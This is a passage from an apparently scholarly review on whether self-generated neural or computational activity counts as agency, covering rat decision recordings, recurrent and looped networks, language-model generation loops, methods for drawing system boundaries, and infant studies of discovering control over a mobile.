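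At commitment, the largest eigenvalue rose more in the recurrent networks than in the feedforward ones. The difference was clearer with the delay (p = 0.00013) than without it (p = 0.013), and a second set of 36 networks gave similar results. In the delay task, all three recurrent types had higher median changes than all three feedforward types. One of the 20 possible orderings of recurrent and feedforward types would separate them this completely in the predicted direction.

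Without the delay, only the LSTM had a higher median change than the best feedforward type, the convolutional network. The difference between recurrent and feedforward networks also became unreliable in this version when the study timed commitment by when an ideal observer of the clicks would have decided. The autonomous share did not usefully distinguish the two families.

This is better evidence about architecture than the comparison with brains, but two equally accurate networks can still behave differently, because they can make their mistakes on different trials. A stricter test would unroll a trained recurrent network into a series of feedforward stages. The activity of the first stage at the first step, the second at the second step and so on would exactly match the recurrent network's activity over time, so any measure calculated from those recordings would give the same result for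 both. The control therefore shows that recurrent and feedforward networks tend to learn different solutions to this task, not that the eigenvalue detects loops.

### Two labels for the same rat recordings

Luo and colleagues found that clicks dominated the early part of each decision, but the 2026 study labels the same recordings autonomous-dominated throughout. One reason is that the two studies divide up different quantities. Luo and colleagues compared how fast the decision state would move with and without clicks. The 2026 study's autonomous share is a share of the variance in the next state, which includes everything that carries over unchanged from the current state.

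These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose each click randomly changes a running total by +1 or −1, and the total stays the same between clicks. The input then drives all of the total's movement. After 20 clicks, the total has a variance of 20, and the next click raises this to 21. The previous total therefore explains 95 per cent of the variance in the new total, and the latest click explains 5 per cent.

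This explanation is incomplete because the input in the later study included both the running difference between left and right clicks and its latest change. That input would explain almost all the variance in a perfect running total, but it explained less than 8 per cent in the recordings. The studies also analysed different neural activity, which probably matters. Luo and colleagues accounted separately for changes in each neuron's baseline firing and then fitted two dimensions related to the decision. The later study used the eight largest patterns in all the recorded activity, many of which may have had little to do with the clicks. In that study, "autonomous-dominated" means only that the current state explained more of the variance than the click variables did, and about two thirds of the variance remained unexplained.

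The studies do agree that the internal dynamics become more persistent after commitment. In the reanalysis, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 0.90 to 0.93. It rose in 75 of 115 sessions, and the median change within a session was an increase of 0.016. The evidence that this increase is tied to commitment is weaker. The increase was larger than the one after the clicks began, but this comparison depended on the choice of time windows and was not robust across the 12 rats.

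The input share peaked about 75 milliseconds after commitment and was still higher than before, at 0.074 compared with 0.055. This does not necessarily mean new clicks still affected the decision. The running difference in clicks predicts which side the rat has chosen, so it can remain correlated with brain activity after the rat has stopped listening.

Huang and colleagues had also analysed the recordings from four of these rats. They too found that internal activity decayed more slowly after commitment. A measure of how easily inputs could move the neural state fell by a median of 48 per cent. All three studies used the same recordings, so their agreement shows that the change does not depend on one method of analysis, but it isn't a replication in new animals.

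### Comparing recurrent networks while accounting for input

Huang and colleagues designed InputDSA to measure how similar two systems are. The method estimates each system's internal dynamics (A) and the effects of its input (B), then compares the series B, AB, A²B and so on, which describes the effect of an input pulse immediately, one step later, two steps later and so on. It rotates one system's coordinates to match the other's as closely as possible and takes the remaining difference as the distance between the systems. The same rotation also lets researchers compare A and B separately.

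They applied it to 15 recurrent networks trained on the simulated odour-tracking task mentioned earlier. The five best agents resembled one another in how input affected them and differed clearly from five agents that never found the source. Success in this task was therefore associated with how the agents responded to input, but the internal dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly.

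An agent's movements also change what it smells, so its input partly depends on its state. Huang and colleagues list this kind of dependence as a difficulty for their method. In networks trained to reach for targets, they also found that comparisons of the internal dynamics changed little when they replaced the true input with random numbers. The comparisons are therefore robust, but a stable result does not show that the method has removed the input's effects correctly.

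Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, used the method on networks with fixed recurrent connections, some of them arranged in modules like those of real brains. They selected 100 networks with varied wiring and trained each to control simulated bodies. Across all 4,950 pairs of networks, differences in wiring did not predict differences in performance. The best networks had similar dynamics despite their varied structures, so a recurrent network's wiring may be a poor guide to how it behaves.

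Subspace identification was unstable on these networks and gave distances of more than a million, so Mai and Clarke used an ordinary regression instead. This was reasonable because they could record every unit. But the input included each agent's previous action, which depended on the network's own state, so it is uncertain how well the regression separated internal dynamics from input.

### The loop through generated text

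A standard language model is feedforward while it calculates one token, because activity passes through its layers only once. It then adds the token to the text and processes the extended text to produce the next one, which creates a loop. Earlier activity can also influence later tokens through the attention mechanism, but that activity is a function of the text. Given the model's weights, the text is therefore the only state that has to persist between tokens. An experimenter can intervene on this loop by replacing some of the generated words.

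*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats a language model generating text as a system whose state is the whole text so far. The state grows with every token and so never repeats, which means the model has attractors only if we consider just the most recent tokens. A well-known attractor of this kind is the repetition loop, in which a model keeps writing the same phrase.

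How easily a model escapes depends on its temperature, T, which controls how often it chooses less likely tokens. Suppose the model's score for the repeated token is higher than its score for the best alternative by a gap of Δ. When escape is unlikely, its probability at each step is about e^(−Δ/T). Over N tokens, we can expect about one escape if

N · e^(−Δ/T) = 1, or T = Δ / ln N

If Δ = 5, this gives a temperature of 1.09 for 100 tokens and 0.54 for 10,000. In experiments with the open models GPT-2 and Pythia, Farid found that the gap grows as the repetition continues and then levels off, and that the required temperature then falls as N increases, as in this example.

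Farid also tried raising the temperature when a loop began and deleting the repeated text. These methods stopped exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. A repetition loop is a clear case of activity that a system sustains through its own output, and it is also a failure of control, like a seizure.

Generation becomes a continuous system when a language model takes as its next input an average of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) shows that this system can produce cycles or chaos. At a high enough temperature, differences between states always shrink, so chaos is impossible. Ordinary language models choose a single token at each step, so these results do not directly describe how they generate text.

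*The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* looked for a rise in persistence across generated tokens when the five models gave their answers. It found no significant rise in any of 54 tests, but the tests were too imprecise to be informative. Their confidence intervals were 0.5 to 2.9 wide, while the median rise in the rats was 0.016. The eigenvalue estimate is also unreliable when a model's input at each step is its own previous output, as it was here. The study did not test models that reason at length before answering, which rely much more on feeding their output back as input.

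### Transformers that reuse their layers

Some newer language models, called looped transformers, also have a loop inside the calculation of each token, sending activity through the same group of layers several times. With a fixed number of passes, they do the same calculation as a deeper feedforward network whose layers repeat the same weights, so they are a practical case of unfolding. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues found that on artificial reasoning problems, such as addition, a k-layer transformer looped L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary one with kL separate layers.

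Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 passes on mathematics problems. In three of them (Huginn-0125, Parcae and a modified Llama), the activity after each layer soon became almost the same on every pass. In the fourth, Ouro, the activity kept drifting. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* also found that Huginn converges, and describes Ouro as mildly chaotic.

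The three models that settle receive the original input again on every pass. Blayney and colleagues tested the effect of this in untrained networks and found that all of them were unstable without the repeated input, while most types were stable with it. Leaving out the nonlinear part, they write the update as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e

where e is the input, which stays the same on every pass. In the modified Llama, the largest eigenvalue of A had a size of 0.48. At that rate, less than 1 per cent of a disturbance remains after seven passes.

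In this linear approximation, the loop always settles at the same state for a given input, wherever it starts. For example, if A is 0.5, B is 1 and e is 1, x approaches 2 from any starting value, and it falls to zero if e becomes zero. The input therefore determines the final state, although the loop helps calculate it. The full models also have nonlinear parts, which could create several resting states for the same input. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, notes that information can pass between iterations either in the part of the state that the loop carries over directly or through the output of the layers, so a small eigenvalue of A does not rule out memory. Running a model on the same text from several random starting states, and checking whether every run ends in the same state, would show whether the loop keeps anything that the text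 did not supply.

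## Where the system ends and its environment begins

Two binary units, A and B, swap states at every step. If we treat A as the system and B as its environment, B alone determines what A does next, and A's conditional autonomy (A₀) is 0 bits. If we treat both units as one system, nothing outside affects it, and its present state determines its next one. The pair then has 2 bits of autonomy when its four starting states (00, 01, 10 and 11) are equally likely. The two results differ only because we moved the system boundary, not because anything physical changed.

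Intervening on the units doesn't determine where to put the boundary. Flipping unit A changes unit B one step later and A again one step after that. The disturbance is gone from A after one step if the experimenter holds B fixed, as one might an environment, but it lasts forever if both units run freely. The experimenter has to assume a boundary already to decide which units to hold fixed.

### Brains, bodies and sensors

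For a single brain area, such as the frontal cortex, signals from all other areas are input. For the whole brain, those signals are internal activity, and input arrives only through the sensory nerves and the blood. For the brain and body together, input includes light, sound and forces on the limbs. The build-up of activity before a movement could therefore be input-driven in every area that researchers record but self-originated in the brain as a whole, just as A and B are each input-driven but the pair is not.

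Including the body in the system matters most when movements change what the brain senses. In the arm simulations described earlier, feedback from the arm is an input if the system is only the network, but it is part of the system's own dynamics if the system also includes the arm.

Moving a sensor inside the boundary can make a passive system look more autonomous. Suppose a sensor records an outside coin toss at each step, and an inner unit copies the sensor one step later. For the inner unit alone, A* and A₀ are both 0 bits. With the sensor included, the system's present state determines the inner unit's next state, so both measures rise to 1 bit. That bit comes entirely from the previous toss, so A₁, which takes one earlier environment state into account, is 0.

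### The boundary of a language-model agent

A language model's weights do not change while it writes an answer, so they are part of the rule F. The boundary determines what counts as state and what counts as input.

| System | Input | The system's own state |
|---|---|---|
| The network during one pass | The whole text so far, including words the model wrote | Activity in the layers |
| The model with its growing text | New messages and results from tools | The text so far |
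| The model with its tools and stored memory | New messages, and web pages or files that others wrote | The text, the saved notes and the state of the tools |

During one pass through a language model, the text determines all of the model's activity. If we count the text as part of the system, a sentence the model wrote a minute ago is no longer input. When no new messages arrive and the model always picks the most likely word, the present text determines everything that follows, and the user's original request is a starting state. When the model picks words at random, we have to decide whether the random number generator is part of the system too.

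Suppose an agent saves a note about checking a server and reads it the next day in a new conversation. The agent checks the server in response to input if its memory is outside the system's boundary, but because of the system's own earlier state if the memory is inside. Editing the note and watching what the agent does would show whether the action depends on the note, but not which side of the boundary the note is on. Deciding where to draw the boundary is harder if other people or agents can write to the same file, since the agent then produced only some of its contents. Two language models that each see only the other's latest message are in much the same position as A and B.

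*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) holds that an agent's boundary need not coincide with the body, and that technology can change this boundary for the people who use it. The paper suggests inferring the boundary from data, and there are several proposals for how to do that.

### Widening the boundary while prediction improves

Krakauer and colleagues want to discover individuals instead of assuming in advance what they are. They define an individual as a collection of processes that carries information from its past into its future, whether or not it has a membrane. Their procedure starts with a small set of variables, adds others from the environment and checks the effect of each addition. If autonomy rises and the information flow from the environment falls, the added variable probably belongs to the individual. If autonomy does not rise, the variable belongs to the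 environment. For example, they expect that including an animal's metabolism would make its behaviour more predictable, while including a second animal's limbs would not.

The procedure works for the copying pair. When it starts from A, adding B raises A* from 0 to 2 bits and lowers the flow from the environment from 1 bit to 0.

It is hard to know when to stop enlarging the system, because neither autonomy measure can fall as it grows. In the 2020 version of their paper, Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty for size. A fixed penalty per unit may not be enough. Suppose we add a one-bit clock that has no connection to A or B. A* rises from 2 to 3 bits, which is still 1 bit per unit, so any fixed penalty that allows the pair also allows the clock. The information flow is more useful here. It was already 0 for the pair, so the clock cannot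 lower it and fails that half of the test.

But an addition can pass both halves of the test merely because it drives the system. In the one-bit copy described earlier, adding the environment's bit to the system raises A* from 0.53 to 1 bit and lowers the flow from 0.47 to 0. By the same reasoning, the boundary of a plant that turns toward the sun could expand to include the sun.

### The subset with the most integrated information

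Integrated information, Φ, avoids both of these mistakes because, in later versions of the theory, it is zero for a system that includes an unrelated clock and for a follower together with its driver. Under this proposal, a boundary surrounds a subset of units whose Φ is a local maximum, higher than that of slightly larger or smaller subsets. Finding these maxima requires calculating Φ for every subset.

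Marshall and colleagues did this for their model of the proteins that regulate cell division in yeast. They left out one of the nine proteins because it sends signals to the others but receives none. With the network in its final state, five subsets of the other eight proteins had a Φ above zero, and three of those were local maxima:

- All eight proteins had a Φ of 0.431.
- A group of three had a Φ of 0.090. These were the three proteins that, when held in their final state one at a time, brought the network to its normal end state from more starting points.
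- A group of six had a Φ of 0.001.

The group of eight was a local maximum in all eight states of the division cycle for which Marshall and colleagues could calculate Φ. They then analysed a reduced network with only the connections it needs to go through the same cycle. As a whole, this network had a Φ of zero. Its largest integrated part had six proteins and was a local maximum in only three of the eight states. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the full network maintains its own boundary and the reduced one does not, although both go through the same cycle.

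This comparison shows that behaviour does not determine the boundary, but it isn't a demanding test of whether Φ can be used to identify one. The model contained only proteins that biologists already considered important for cell division, and the largest boundary found enclosed the whole model. A better test would include much more of the cell and its surroundings. Marshall and colleagues note that the cell membrane might then fall outside the boundary, as a helpful background condition.

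A more basic objection is that Φ may not have a single value. In version 3.0 of the theory, part of the calculation identifies which units each group constrains most. Several sets of units can tie, and the theory does not specify which to use, although the choice affects Φ. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, calculated every permitted value for ten published systems. Only one system, a pair of copying units, had a single value, which was 1. A connected pair of AND and OR gates had 83 values. The group of three yeast proteins had 244, ranging from 0 to 0.83 bits. Because that range includes 0, the theory does not determine whether the proteins form an integrated system at all. The larger yeast groups were too big to check.

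The software researchers usually use to compute Φ selects the largest of the tied sets. Hanson and Walker show that this does not solve the problem, because sets of the same size can also tie. Another proposal discards all tied sets, but this gives the AND and OR pair a Φ of zero even though each unit combines information from both units.

### A boundary that moves

Marshall and colleagues treat a stable boundary as a sign of autonomy. By contrast, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia propose in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* that an agent can extend its boundary into the environment and withdraw it again.

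Aguilera and colleagues' model consists of a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E, each a unit with a value of +1 or −1. The units form a loop in which E influences S, S influences M, and M influences E. M also has a direct connection back to S, which lets the agent affect its own sensory input. A unit's next value is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2h)), where h is the weighted sum of its inputs. Each unit's connection to itself has a strength of 0.25, and the connections around the loop have a strength of 1. They varied the strength of the connection from M back to S and compared the Φ of the agent (S and M) with the Φ of all three units.

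When this connection was weak, the three units together had the higher Φ, so there was no separate agent. When it was strong, the agent had the higher Φ, but the environment hardly affected it. At a strength of about 1.1, the boundary moved back and forth between enclosing only the agent and enclosing the whole system, depending on the network's current state.

To measure this movement, they take the difference between the two Φ values in each state. Their measure of agency is the average size of the difference minus the size of the average difference. If the agent's Φ is always higher by 0.1, the measure is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it is higher by 0.1 half the time and lower by 0.1 the other half, the measure is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

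In a second experiment, a similar agent moved between two squares, one lit and one dark, and had to spend as much time as possible in the light. The light switched squares with a probability of 1/32 at each step. Aguilera and colleagues evolved populations of 100 agents over 5,000 generations at 36 strengths of coupling between agent and environment, and analysed the 20 best agents at each strength. Most of these agents scored zero on the measure at most strengths, but around a strength of 1, most scored above zero.

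Aguilera and colleagues speculate that the task was possible but not trivial at this strength, so agents had to combine noisy sensory information with their own state. Agents were more successful when the coupling was stronger, and many of the most successful ones had a fixed boundary, so a moving boundary is not necessary for doing the task well. The network in the first experiment had no task and had not evolved, yet its boundary moved once one connection had the right strength, which also counts against treating the measure as a sign of agency.

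### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. If z is the state of the inside, s the state of the outside and b the state of the blanket, the condition is

p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) p(z | b)

Once we know the state of a system's Markov blanket, we learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework for describing how things persist and interact with their surroundings.

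Even when the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through a boundary, the boundary's present state may not form a Markov blanket between them. Suppose a boundary unit tosses a coin at every step, and an inner unit and an outer unit both copy the result one step later. The inner and outer units always match, but by then the boundary unit has made a new toss, so its present state doesn't separate them statistically, although its history does. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that blankets based on present states are difficult to obtain in systems out of equilibrium, which include all living things.

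*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) defines blankets over histories and presents an algorithm for finding them. The algorithm labels every element at every moment as internal, boundary or external. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from internal to external. Because almost any collection of elements has a blanket, the algorithm favours labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system changes.

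The algorithm was tested on a simulation of Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball striking one end makes a ball swing out at the other. It most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly still ones as the environment, with balls joining the boundary briefly during collisions. Its second most common solution labelled the still balls as the boundary, the moving ball on one side as the object, and the moving ball on the other side as the environment. Both descriptions are sensible, and people see the toy both ways. But the object includes different balls in each description, so the same motion can count as internal in one and external in the other.

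In another test, the algorithm analysed a cell-like cluster of simulated particles and identified five objects: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are stages in the development of the same part. The five categories may be useful, but they do not give the cell a single lasting boundary.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) object that researchers use "Markov blanket" both for part of a scientist's statistical model (a "Pearl blanket") and for a supposed real boundary in the world (a "Friston blanket"). They consider Pearl blankets well supported but of little use for settling philosophical questions about the mind. They think Friston blankets could help settle these questions, but only with strong theoretical assumptions. Finding a blanket in a model of an agent is therefore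 not enough to show that the agent has that boundary.

### Systems whose material keeps changing

So far, a boundary has mostly meant a fixed list of parts. Bertschinger and colleagues also tried their measures on two systems for which no such list works, and concluded in *Autonomy* that the distinction between system and environment is less straightforward than it seems.

One example was the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. If the system is a fixed patch of the grid, a passing glider is input from outside. If the system is the pattern itself, its present shape determines its next one as long as the surrounding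 cells are dead. If we ignore its location on the grid, the glider behaves like a clock with four positions and has an A* of 2 bits.

Treating the pattern as the system requires a rule for recognising it from one step to the next. Recognising a glider becomes difficult when it hits something. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those that don't, and maps the glider's responses only to the second kind. This is reasonable because a destroyed glider has no next state, but an autonomy measure that left out destructive disturbances would ignore the cases where the environment affects the glider most.

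The other system was an automaton that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974 to illustrate autopoiesis, in which a system produces its own parts and its own boundary. A catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, and the links join to form a closed membrane. Raw material can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst cannot. Links decay, and new ones fill the gaps.

If we define this system as its original particles, it slowly scatters across the grid, and if we define it as a fixed region, it loses its identity when the membrane moves. The natural choice is the membrane and whatever it currently encloses, but then particles enter and leave the system without changing its organisation. In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) similarly identifies an organism with the information in its organisation, and points out that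 the person remains while the body replaces almost all its molecules.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can follow a boundary through changing material because its labels can change over time. In a simulation of a burning fuse, it usually labelled the burning region as the object, with a boundary at the front and the back, and followed it along the fuse. It sometimes labelled the burnt part as the object instead, but this solution scored worse. Since a flame is hardly an agent, finding such a boundary does not show that a system is one.

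### Time scale and level of description

The copying pair also looks different if we record it only at every second step. Each unit's state two steps from now is always the same as its present state, so each appears to hold 1 bit by itself. By the simple formula given earlier, the pair's Φ is 2 bits for single steps, because neither unit's present state predicts its next one. For double steps Φ is 0, because each unit's present state fully predicts its state two steps later. The pair therefore looks like two separate systems when recorded at every second step, but like a single system when recorded at every step.

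In brain imaging too, scanning only every second or two can make a loop between two areas look like persistence within each. Krakauer and colleagues warn that regularities may be invisible at very short or very long time scales, and they think the right scale should emerge from the search for individuals.

Grouping small parts into larger ones can also change the boundary. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* analyses a logic circuit that can be described as NOR gates, as AND and OR gates built from them, or as larger majority units, which follow the majority of their inputs. Φ had a local maximum at each level: 0.453 for the NOR gates, 0.080 for the AND and OR gates, and 2.333 for the majority units. Most other ways of grouping the gates gave a Φ of zero.

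One could choose the level with the highest Φ, or accept all three. For Krakauer and colleagues, individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants, and individuality can come in degrees. On that view, an ant's response to a signal from another ant is input-driven in the ant but may be self-originated in the colony.

### Discovered or chosen?

Those who think boundaries are discovered can point out that most groupings fail these tests. Krakauer and colleagues imagine visitors to another planet who identify individuals there from measurements alone, without knowing what life there looks like. Marshall and colleagues similarly hold that an autonomous system's causal structure determines its boundaries.

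The opposing view is that a boundary depends on the question someone is asking. A surgeon replacing a retina may need to treat it as separate from the brain, while someone studying vision may treat the two as one system. Beck and Ramstead take a similar position, saying that their labels are useful for prediction and compression but have no special metaphysical significance.

The dispute over Markov blankets is similar. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish are the same idea in different mathematical settings, one for static inference and the other for systems that change randomly over time. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the distinction but place the two kinds on a continuum. They argue that a blanket can usefully approximate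 a real boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings, without being that boundary.

The examples in this section suggest that a system's boundary depends on the question being asked, at least with the methods available now. The copying pair is one system at one time scale and two at another, and Newton's cradle has two reasonable divisions at the same time scale. But once the variables, the time step and the measure are specified, everyone who calculates whether A has 0 bits of autonomy will get the same answer. Anyone who claims that a brain area or a language-model agent originates its own activity should therefore specify these choices and report whether the result changes when the boundary moves to include, for example, the thalamus or the agent's saved notes.

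## What self-generated activity would need in order to count as agency

A pendulum clock generates its own rhythm, and that rhythm moves its hands, but hardly anyone considers a clock an agent. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, describes agency as an entity's ability to control its actions on the basis of its own purposes, goals or reasons. Getting from self-originated activity to agency in this sense takes an argument with four premises:

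1. The activity arises inside the system.
2. That activity controls what the system does.
3. The control belongs to the system as a whole, and not only to one of its parts.
4. The control serves the system's own goals.

If all four are true, the system is an agent. Most of the proposed signatures bear only on premise 1.

| Premise | Evidence that can support it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
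| 1. Inside the system | Autonomy measures; activity that continues after experimenters silence the input | A feedforward chain that stores old input scores highly |
| 2. Controls action | Lesions and stimulation; hidden units' share of an action's causes | A hidden unit may only relay a sensor's signal |
| 3. Whole system | Φ; large-scale variables that predict themselves | Φ can be high in a network whose activity never changes |
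| 4. Own goals | Changing the circumstances and checking whether the system still reaches the same result | Someone else may have chosen the result |

The premises must also be about the same activity. The zebrafish lesions, for example, support premise 2 for certain hindbrain neurons but do not establish premise 1 for those neurons, because the signal may start elsewhere.

Three systems are useful test cases: the clock, a bacterium swimming towards food, and one of the simulated agents mentioned earlier, whose recurrent network learned to track an odour to its source. The clock fails premise 4. Most of the disagreement is about the trained network.

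### Eight criteria for causing one's own actions

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that a whole organism can cause things. They respond to three objections: that what an organism does is determined by its surroundings, by some part inside it, or by the particles it consists of. They answer with eight criteria for agency, and endogenous (internally generated) activity is only one of them. They discuss the bacterium themselves, and the table applies the same criteria to the other two systems.

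| Criterion | Clock | Bacterium | Odour-tracking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary, and work that keeps the inside different from the surroundings | A case and stored energy | Yes | Only the computer has these |
| Persistence: lasting over time, in living things by constant rebuilding | Lasts passively | Rebuilds itself | Stored weights last passively |
| Endogenous activity: the system starts its own actions | Yes | Yes | Partly |
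| Holistic integration: no part works in isolation | Low | High | Unknown |
| Low-level indeterminacy: the particles do not fix what happens next | Yes, like all matter | Yes | Yes, but the hardware suppresses its effects |
| Multiple realisability: many detailed states have the same effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historicity: past selection or learning explains the system's responses | Designed; does not learn | Evolution | Training |
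| Agent-level normativity: results are good or bad for the whole system | No | Yes | Only by a standard its trainers chose |

Potter and Mitchell's evidence of endogenous activity includes circuits that spontaneously produce the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying. They also cite brain scans in which a task typically adds only 1 to 2 per cent to the background activity. The scans are weaker evidence because they don't show where the background activity comes from.

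Their case for integration relies on the bacterium. A well-understood pathway leads from a receptor that detects food to the flagellum, the rotating tail that moves the cell, but the cell's metabolic state changes how this pathway responds to the same stimulus. The pathway looks like a simple chain only when experimenters hold the metabolic state constant. The pathway alone therefore does not determine the behaviour, although one part of the cell could still have most of the influence.

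A simple example of multiple realisability is a neuron that fires when at least three of its five inputs are active. Sixteen of the 32 possible input patterns make it fire, and exchanging one of these for another does not affect whether it fires. The cause of the firing is therefore that at least three inputs were active. Potter and Mitchell combine this point with quantum indeterminacy, which they think leaves room for higher-level causes. However, the example would work just as well in a deterministic simulation, so indeterminacy adds little to this part of the argument.

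History matters because it explains why a system responds as it does. A food chemical triggers a bacterium's movement, but the bacterium has the machinery to respond because ancestors that moved towards such chemicals survived. Potter and Mitchell call this history a "structuring cause". On their account, it gives the chemical a meaning for the bacterium, and that meaning belongs to the whole cell because the cell survives or dies as a whole.

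Potter and Mitchell treat every criterion as necessary but also as a matter of degree, and they expect different systems to have different "agency profiles". They do not say how much of each a system needs, so it is unclear whether the clock, which meets several criteria to some extent, counts as an agent. They also consider agent causation insufficient for free will, which they think requires the further ability to reason about one's own reasons.

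### Discovering that a movement has an effect

Human fetuses begin to move spontaneously at about 7.5 weeks of gestation (Fujihira and Taga, 2023, *Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy*), so self-generated movement comes long before anything that looks purposeful. Kelso, in *On the Self-Organizing Origins of Agency* (2016), proposes that agency begins when a baby discovers that such movements change the world. If a spontaneous kick produces an interesting effect, the baby kicks more, which produces more of the effect. Kelso argues that this positive feedback leads to a phase transition, a sudden change in the joint behaviour of baby and surroundings, when the baby realises that it can make things happen.

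The psychologist Jean Piaget described something similar in his son Laurent, who was almost three months old. When a rattle was connected to Laurent's right arm, its first shake frightened him, but he was soon swinging that arm regularly while the left stayed almost still. About thirty years later, Rovee and Rovee tied ribbons from an overhead mobile to the ankles of babies aged three to four months. Within minutes, these babies kicked three or four times as often as babies whose mobile moved regardless of what they did.

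Kelso's model has one equation for the leg, which oscillates by itself, one for the mobile, which swings when pushed and then comes to rest, and one for the coupling between them. The model reproduces the rise in kicking and its gradual decline after the leg is disconnected from the mobile. But Kelso knew of no study that had recorded how the mobile moved, so nobody had measured the coupling on which the theory depends.

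*Meaning from movement and stillness* (Sloan, Jones and Kelso, 2023) reports these measurements in 16 babies aged three to four months. The babies lay under a still mobile, then watched an experimenter move it, and then controlled it with one foot for up to six minutes. Finally, the researchers disconnected the mobile.

The correlation between the velocities of the foot and the mobile rose from 0.24 when the experimenter moved the mobile to 0.73 when the foot did. The apparatus made the mobile turn faster when the foot pulled harder, so this rise provides little information about the babies. Their movements are more informative. The babies moved 34 per cent less when the experimenter started the mobile, which counts against the idea that a moving mobile simply stimulates kicking. In their most active minute of control, they moved the connected foot 10.1 metres on average, compared with 6.4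 metres in the first minute. Picking the most active minute makes some difference inevitable, but the foot still moved 10.3 metres per minute after the disconnection, when kicking no longer moved the mobile. Sloan and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to regain control. Since the phases always came in the same order, growing restlessness could also have contributed.

The evidence for a phase transition is weaker. The researchers looked for each baby's largest increase in movement rate and treated it as a possible moment of discovery. One baby's rate nearly doubled after about 95 seconds, but any uneven record has a largest increase somewhere. Physical systems usually fluctuate more as they approach a phase transition. Some babies' movements did too, but others, including this baby's, fluctuated less. Sloan and colleagues have an interpretation for either pattern, so the fluctuations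 are not a strict test. Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?* mentions another baby who doubled her activity but showed no sign of discovering her control.

More kicking can also arise without knowledge of cause and effect. In *Infants and Mobiles*, Xu and Triesch (2026) discuss a simulated "babybot" that moves the connected limb more, simply because the mobile's movement counts as a reward. They argue that such a model does not explain the burst of extra kicking that often follows disconnection. Their own model, which does produce a burst, estimates each limb's influence by comparing how the mobile moves when that limb is active with how it moves overall. When an expected effect does not occur, surprise increases the tendency to repeat the action.

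Brain recordings support this explanation. In *From movement to action*, some babies' EEG showed a response typical of violated expectations when their movements stopped having an effect. These babies also had a stronger burst of movement in the limb that had produced the effect. These responses are better evidence that the babies had learned what their movements did than increased kicking would be. They still aren't evidence of the conscious realisation that Kelso describes, since Xu and Triesch obtained a burst from a model that learns only nine probability distributions of 49 numbers each.

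A clock could not meet Kelso's condition, because the position of its hands does not affect what its mechanism does next. A bacterium compares concentrations as it swims, so its movements do change its input, but it can do this without distinguishing the changes it causes from other changes. An artificial network may come closer. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) reports that a model whose neural network predicts the outcomes of its actions reproduced the classic findings with babies.

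### Large-scale variables that follow their own rules

A small circuit within a network might be responsible for learning what the network's actions do, but Premise 3 requires control by the whole system. A possible sign of organisation at that level is a large-scale variable whose future can be predicted without knowing what the individual parts are doing.

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, turn this into a measurement. If X is the state of all the parts and Y is a variable calculated from them, the dynamical dependence of Y on X is

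T(X → Y) = H(Yₜ | past of Y) − H(Yₜ | past of Y and X)

This is the transfer entropy from the parts to the large-scale variable Y. If it is zero, Y is dynamically independent of the parts. When there is an environment, both terms also condition on the environment's past.

Suppose that at each time step, each of two units keeps 0.5 of its own activity, receives 0.4 of the other's and adds its own random noise. The next sum of their activities is then 0.9 times the present sum, plus noise. Knowing the individual activities does not improve the prediction, so the sum is dynamically independent. If the second unit kept only 0.1 of its own activity, the next sum would be 0.9 of the first unit's activity plus 0.5 of the second's, plus noise. Knowing the individual activities would then improve the prediction, so the sum would no longer be dynamically independent.

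Barnett and Seth stress that most large-scale variables fail this test, so passing it reveals something about a system's organisation. But one of their examples of passing is a galaxy's average position and total momentum, which can be predicted without tracking individual stars. The position of a clock's hands also passes, because knowing where every molecule in the gears is would hardly improve the prediction. A variable can pass even if its past is a poor guide to its future. If the two units produced only fresh noise at each step, their sum would still be independent. The measure also takes the boundary between system and environment as given, and it does not show that Y controls any action.

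Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, add that an agent must generate its own large-scale variables and that these must then constrain its parts, an influence they call downward causation. In a bacterium, for example, biochemical networks condense many molecular events into the level of a signalling molecule, which affects how the flagellum moves.

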